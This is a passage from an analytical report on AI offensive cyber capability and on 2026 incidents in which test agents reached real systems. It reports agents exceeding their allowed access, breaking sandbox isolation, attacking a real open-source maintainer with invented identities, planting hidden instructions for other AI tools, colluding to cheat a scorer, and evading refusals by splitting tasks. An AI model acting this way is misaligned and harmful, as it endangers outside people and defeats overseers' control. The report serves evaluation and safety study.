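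Most of the account relies on Anthropic's own statements. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, points out that the company published no *indicators of compromise*, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Investigators usually share these so that other organisations can check whether they are victims too. The SC Media commentary adds that Anthropic did not explain how it had identified the group, and that no government intelligence agency had publicly confirmed the attribution at the time. These gaps don't make the account false, but they mean that the figure of 80–90% deserves less weight than Mozilla's list of repaired bugs.

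Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes many more cases, all disrupted by the company between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm. They include a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who were producing exploits, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they are not typical misuse, WDBO reports. They can therefore show what some attackers have tried, but not how often attacks with AI succeed. The selection also leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice and those who used another developer's model.

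### Why ability changes after release

A developer with a test score and a release date has to estimate how the model will do in other people's hands. Some changes will raise what it can achieve and others will lower it. The evidence for each is uneven:

| Change after release | Direction | Evidence from live use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attempts | Up | Opus 4.6 exploited two Firefox flaws in several hundred runs | Anthropic had removed some protections |
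| Better scaffolds | Up | Mozilla's system made AI bug reports useful | The models improved too |
| New tools | Up | Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads | Downloads do not measure ability |
| Skilled users | Up | GTG-1002's operators directed Claude into real networks | No comparison with less skilled users |
| Fine-tuning of open weights | Up | None in these cases | All of them used Claude, a closed model |
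| Defenders | Down | A change to Firefox's design stopped many attempts | Unknown for GTG-1002's targets |
| Safeguards | Down | Anthropic detected GTG-1002 and banned its accounts | Some break-ins had already succeeded |
| Access checks | Down | Apple's login system blocked simulated clicks | One run |
| Unreliable services | Down | A crash stopped the app agent until a person helped | Very few runs |

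The effect of more attempts is easiest to see. If Anthropic had run its exploit test ten times instead of several hundred, it would most likely have recorded no successes.

Mozilla's experience is good evidence that scaffolds matter, but it doesn't show how much. In earlier experiments, Mozilla asked models such as GPT-4 to read code and point out flaws, but the models raised too many false alarms to be useful. In the newer system, the model writes and runs a test for each suspected bug, so it can discard any it can't reproduce. Mozilla attributes the improvement to both this system and better models. The controlled experiments with scaffolds separated these two effects, though on tasks less demanding than finding flaws in a browser.

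Anthropic studied 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, separates high-risk users from low-risk ones. If that is right, the hospital gang would need to learn to direct several agents more than to write an exploit. But the study covers only people Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may be the best at avoiding detection.

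These cases provide less evidence about fine-tuning than about any other change. The laboratory results with password-locked models suggest that it is unsafe to assume an open model's score will stay the same after further training, but they don't measure how much an attacker could raise it.

Several of these changes also build up over time, so an old failure is weaker evidence than a recent one, even if the model itself hasn't changed.

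Defences are one of the things that lower a model's ability, and the best example comes from Firefox. Researchers had found several ways out of the browser's sandbox that all relied on altering certain shared objects in its most privileged part. Mozilla responded by locking those objects by default instead of fixing each route separately. It later read the logs of its AI system and found many attempts at the same approach, all of which had failed. This shows that a model can be good at finding flaws and still fail against a well-chosen defence, though many hospitals will not have spent as much on security as Mozilla.

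Safeguards slowed GTG-1002 but did not prevent its attacks. Claude Code refused when Murray asked it to write a hacking program. GTG-1002 got round such refusals by claiming to work for legitimate security companies and by dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. The campaign's length and intensity eventually led to its detection, and over the next ten days Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts it identified. Refusals may therefore stop careless users, while monitoring limits how long a determined group can continue.

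Access checks only partly constrained the agent in the app experiment. Apple's rules required a person to set up the developer account and start the public release, and its software rejected simulated clicks when the agent tried to log in. But Apple's review accepted an invented phone number. Checks that require a person to be present seem to have been harder for the agent than checks that only require a plausible answer. A criminal using the agent could do the human steps personally, so these checks would be a greater obstacle to an agent acting alone.

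Unreliable services look like the weakest of these limits. In the research experiment, four rented computers kept crashing because a system folder was missing, and the agent diagnosed and fixed the problem. The agents in that study overcame every such obstacle except the fault in OpenClaw. Before the runs, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

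## The 2026 cases in which tests reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers and evaluators disclosed several hacking tests in which AI agents had acted against people and organisations outside the test. The agents had internet access by design in some tests and by mistake in others, and in one test they broke through the isolation. Nobody could responsibly run such experiments on purpose, so the incidents are rare evidence of what agents can do to real systems. They also show which parts of a test environment are likely to fail.

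### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test run in late July 2026 to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 attempts inside virtual machines that separated the agents from AISI's other systems. Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model for cybersecurity work, made 43 of the attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol made 35.

AISI made the test more permissive than ordinary use in two ways. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, as a capable attacker would, and it switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that normally block dangerous requests. According to Out-Law's summary of AISI's longer technical report, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online.

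AISI later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, slipping harmful code into software that other people will install. The agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project that it wrongly believed was part of the exercise. It used invented identities to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. It also sent messages and files to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI tools to follow.

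The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being careful, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Within about an hour, AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran could have caught the behaviour sooner, but AISI had none.

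The agents used a connection that AISI had given them, and AISI stresses that none escaped from the sandbox or tried to. In Stix and colleagues' terms, the agents had an affordance, but nobody had specified how they were permitted to use it. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

Some of the prompts were also misconfigured, so the agent believed no solution existed within the scope of the task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods. However, in some runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still behaved the same way, so correcting the prompts would not have prevented every case.

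### Counting runs instead of actions

The counts of 17 actions by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol do not establish that Mythos 5 is far worse. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) points out that these are counts, not rates, and that AISI did not establish that it had tested the two models under matching conditions. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained attack.

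Counting runs is fairer. Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) contained at least one unsanctioned action, compared with one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). Even these figures are unreliable estimates, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these messages, so the unsanctioned actions in several of the nine runs could stem partly from one agent's decision to post them.

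AISI found no unsanctioned actions by the other five models, but those models had only 44 runs in total, or about nine each. A model that took such actions in a quarter of its runs would still have about an 8% chance of taking none in nine runs.

### Replaying the attack

On 23 October, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour. AISI gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express. The researchers repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation.

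These edits did not reduce the rate of attacks. When AISI asked, the model agreed that an attack would be harmful, then carried it out anyway. In its reasoning, it justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. AISI calls this *motivated reasoning*, partly because the model never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real, as one would expect it to do sometimes if it were just confused.

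The original transcript also supports this. According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the agent rejected one method early on because real-world harm was "completely off the table". It later concluded that it was using the real GitHub and that the consequences were real, but continued the attack.

The replays are better evidence than the transcript because they changed what the model had been told and measured the effect. If a mistaken belief had caused the attacks, correcting it should have reduced them. But the edits may not have corrected it, because a model in a hacking exercise might take the statement that its target is a real person as part of the scenario. AISI's first report had described the evidence on this as mixed.

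Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from a particular point, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The 83% is not the rate for ordinary runs, because every replay began partway through a run that had led to an attack. The comparison between models is more useful, but it may exaggerate the difference, because the other models had to continue from work that Mythos 5 had done and might never have reached that point themselves.

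Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Replays can't easily settle this, since a model may recognise a replay as a test too.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

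OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that OpenAI began running several models on ExploitGym on 8 July, launching tens of thousands of agents. The models had reduced safeguards, and OpenAI says they communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other organisations' systems. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this.

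The main victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It recovered a record of about 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, 11 days after the experiments began. It stopped its cyber evaluations and connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day.

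METR and Redwood Research then investigated how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Within four hours, the agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym, and they then worked together for days on getting the scorer to accept it.

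The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They had a lot of evidence about what happened but less opportunity to find out why. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI and could not run the internal model. Nobody outside OpenAI could therefore test the model's motives with replays, as AISI did for Mythos 5. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

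In both this case and AISI's, evaluators had separated the agents' sandboxes, but the agents found a shared place outside them where they could exchange information. Sharing information makes an attack more dangerous, and it also invalidates any statistics that treat the runs as independent attempts.

### A fault in a shared test environment

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its past cyber evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. The third party was Irregular, which also tested OpenAI's models. In an OpenAI test, the model was told that it had no internet access, but it did. Its target's fictional name matched a real domain, and the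 model mistook the real site for part of the exercise and exploited it.

Irregular traced the safety test failures that two of its customers disclosed to the same fault in one evaluation scenario. Commissioning tests from outside experts doesn't protect against such faults if developers all rely on the same experts' infrastructure.

Of the affected organisations that Anthropic could reach, two had not detected the activity. In the incident that concerns Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Real machines downloaded and ran it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite having clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make this clearer, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

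This closely resembles what AISI found in October, in a different environment and with a different target. Because the same pattern appeared without AISI's faulty prompts, those prompts are a less likely explanation for Mythos 5's behaviour.

| Test | Internet access | What failed | How people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's ranges | Open on purpose | No explicit limits on its use, some faulty prompts, no live monitoring | A general security alert |
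| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Not intended | Agents broke through the isolation | Suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Open by mistake | The environment's configuration | A review of past runs |

Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have also disclosed undesired behaviour by their agents, according to The Indian Express. Kumari counts an incident with Meta's Muse Spark among those that exposed weaknesses in test environments and access controls. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached GitHub through a leak in its sandbox.

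METR has documented 44 incidents involving major developers' agents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The total includes escapes as well as cases in which agents faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, and to be able to run the models and study their training data. AISI has said it intends to have METR review AISI's own incident too.

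### What the incidents show about capability

The successful break-ins are strong evidence of capability in one respect, because the agents got past whatever defences these organisations had, which no cyber range fully reproduces. At least two of the victims noticed nothing. In OpenAI's case with Irregular, a coincidence of names determined the target, so nobody had chosen it for being easy.

Hugging Face recovered its own record of the intrusion, and GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service. This evidence makes it hard to believe that the disclosures in the best-documented cases were a stunt to show off the models' power, as some commentators wondered, according to Out-Law.

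These successes, however, give only a lower bound on what the agents can do. They show that agents can break into some real systems, but not how often they would succeed. Nobody knows how many real systems the agents tried and failed to enter. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs are about one in 47,000, but that isn't a success rate, because the total includes runs in which the agent had no route to the internet. Calculating a meaningful rate would require the number of runs in which the agent could reach a real target and had some reason to attack it.

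AISI's case provides less evidence of capability, since the attack failed, but more evidence of propensity. Classifiers are separate from the model, so switching them off does not remove what the model learned in training about how to behave. Mythos 5's decision to deceive a maintainer is therefore worrying even though the public can't use the model with its classifiers off. CSIS distinguishes dangerous models from misaligned ones and cites the Hugging Face incident as a case that combined the two.

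None of the cases shows whether normal safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. This is plausible, given how openly the agent discussed its plans in its reasoning, but those systems were not running, so the claim was not tested.

### The same attack in simulation

On 28 September, AISI published results from simulations designed to measure how often models make unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which can't be worked out from the real incidents. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Because everything was simulated, AISI could repeat the test many times without putting anyone at risk.

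These results seem to conflict with those of OpenAI, whose own alignment evaluations found that Astra generally broke security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both can be true. OpenAI was describing an average over many kinds of restriction, and AISI tested one kind of attack. A completed attack also depends on skill as well as willingness:

$$P(\text{completed}) = P(\text{attempted}) \times P(\text{completed} \mid \text{attempted})$$

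Suppose Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both attempted the attack in 35% of runs, but Astra completed 83% of its attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 18%. Astra would then complete the attack in about 29% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 6%, even though they were equally likely to attempt it. An evaluator who wants to know whether a new model behaves worse than earlier ones therefore needs the rate of attempts as well as the rate of completed attacks.

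The rate also depends heavily on the instructions. In one simulation, Astra's malicious actions almost stopped when AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly. Applying the 29.2% figure to Astra's ordinary work would be a mistake.

Simulations also bring back the problem of recognition, since Astra might have been more careful if it had believed that real people were involved. That possibility is less reassuring because Mythos 5 kept attacking after researchers told it that its target was real, although nobody has shown that Astra would do the same. In September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

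### What evaluators changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. By 1 October, it had made enough changes to resume most of its work, though more remains to be done, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring evaluations as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments.

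In August, AISI planned to have its monitoring block out-of-scope actions as well as report them. It was also adding checks that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and it decided that internet access would need a specific justification instead of being the default. It began searching old evaluations for similar behaviour and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time it disclosed the incident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

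Obsolete questions why AISI was running internet-enabled tests without better controls four days after OpenAI's disclosure. The criticism is fair, and AISI largely accepts it. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

The Australian Signals Directorate, a government agency, published broader advice on 12 November. *Securing AI testing environments* covers tests in which agents can run code or use networks, or in which evaluators have reduced the model's safeguards. It asks organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools and access. It also asks them to limit the agent's permissions, use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly, and practise emergency shutdowns.

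The guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. In AISI's simulation, Astra took malicious action in two of 500 runs (0.4%) even with the clearer instructions. If that rate held across as many runs as Anthropic reviewed, more than 500 of them would include malicious actions.

SC Media's commentary argues that when someone discovers a fault months later, customers should be able to find out whether their own tests used the faulty configuration. To make that possible, an evaluator has to record which version of the environment each run used, who approved it and what has changed since.

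### Testing offline or with internet access

The simplest way to protect outsiders is to disconnect the test from the internet. AISI did this for Zero Energy, and both Astra models still solved it every time, so the lack of internet access evidently did not hide their ability to attack that network. According to Help Net Security, the models built or repaired their own tools when they needed them. Working offline also stops agents from looking up answers, which makes their successes easier to trust.

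The argument against offline testing is that attackers use the internet. Irregular writes in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that controlled access is at times critical, because without it "threat scenarios lose fidelity". Irregular has good reason to know the risk of internet access, since most of the problems it found came from internet access controls, but its business also depends on realistic tests.

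The Zero Energy results resolve this concern only for the strongest models. A model that can write its own tools loses little when it can't download them. A weaker model might fail offline but succeed with a tool that any attacker could find in minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, and we can't tell from the test whether internet access would have helped. Isolation is therefore most likely to hide ability in models near the threshold, where a developer most needs an accurate score.

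An evaluator can restrict what an agent may do online instead of choosing between open access and none. AISI gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and they did not need to open accounts, publish code or write to strangers to do that. A connection limited to approved downloads would have been enough, and it would have ruled out the most serious actions in AISI's test. Such a connection would not suit every threat model. An evaluator testing whether an agent can deceive people into helping it would have to simulate those people or recruit volunteers.

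Even a narrow connection adds software that an agent might attack. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting shared infrastructure in a test that was supposed to be isolated, and Irregular's environment was open although it was described as closed in the instructions. A restricted connection therefore needs the same checks and alarms as a fully isolated network.

For the hospital task, the evaluator could keep the offline set-up as the main test. If the agent succeeded there, the gang's internet access would hardly matter, and the evaluator would have no reason to expose anyone to risk. If the agent failed, the evaluator could read the transcripts to see what the agent had lacked. If it was a tool, the evaluator could add it to the offline library and test again. If the agent needed something the library could not supply, the evaluator could try a restricted connection with live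 monitoring, or report that the failure applied only to an attacker without internet access.
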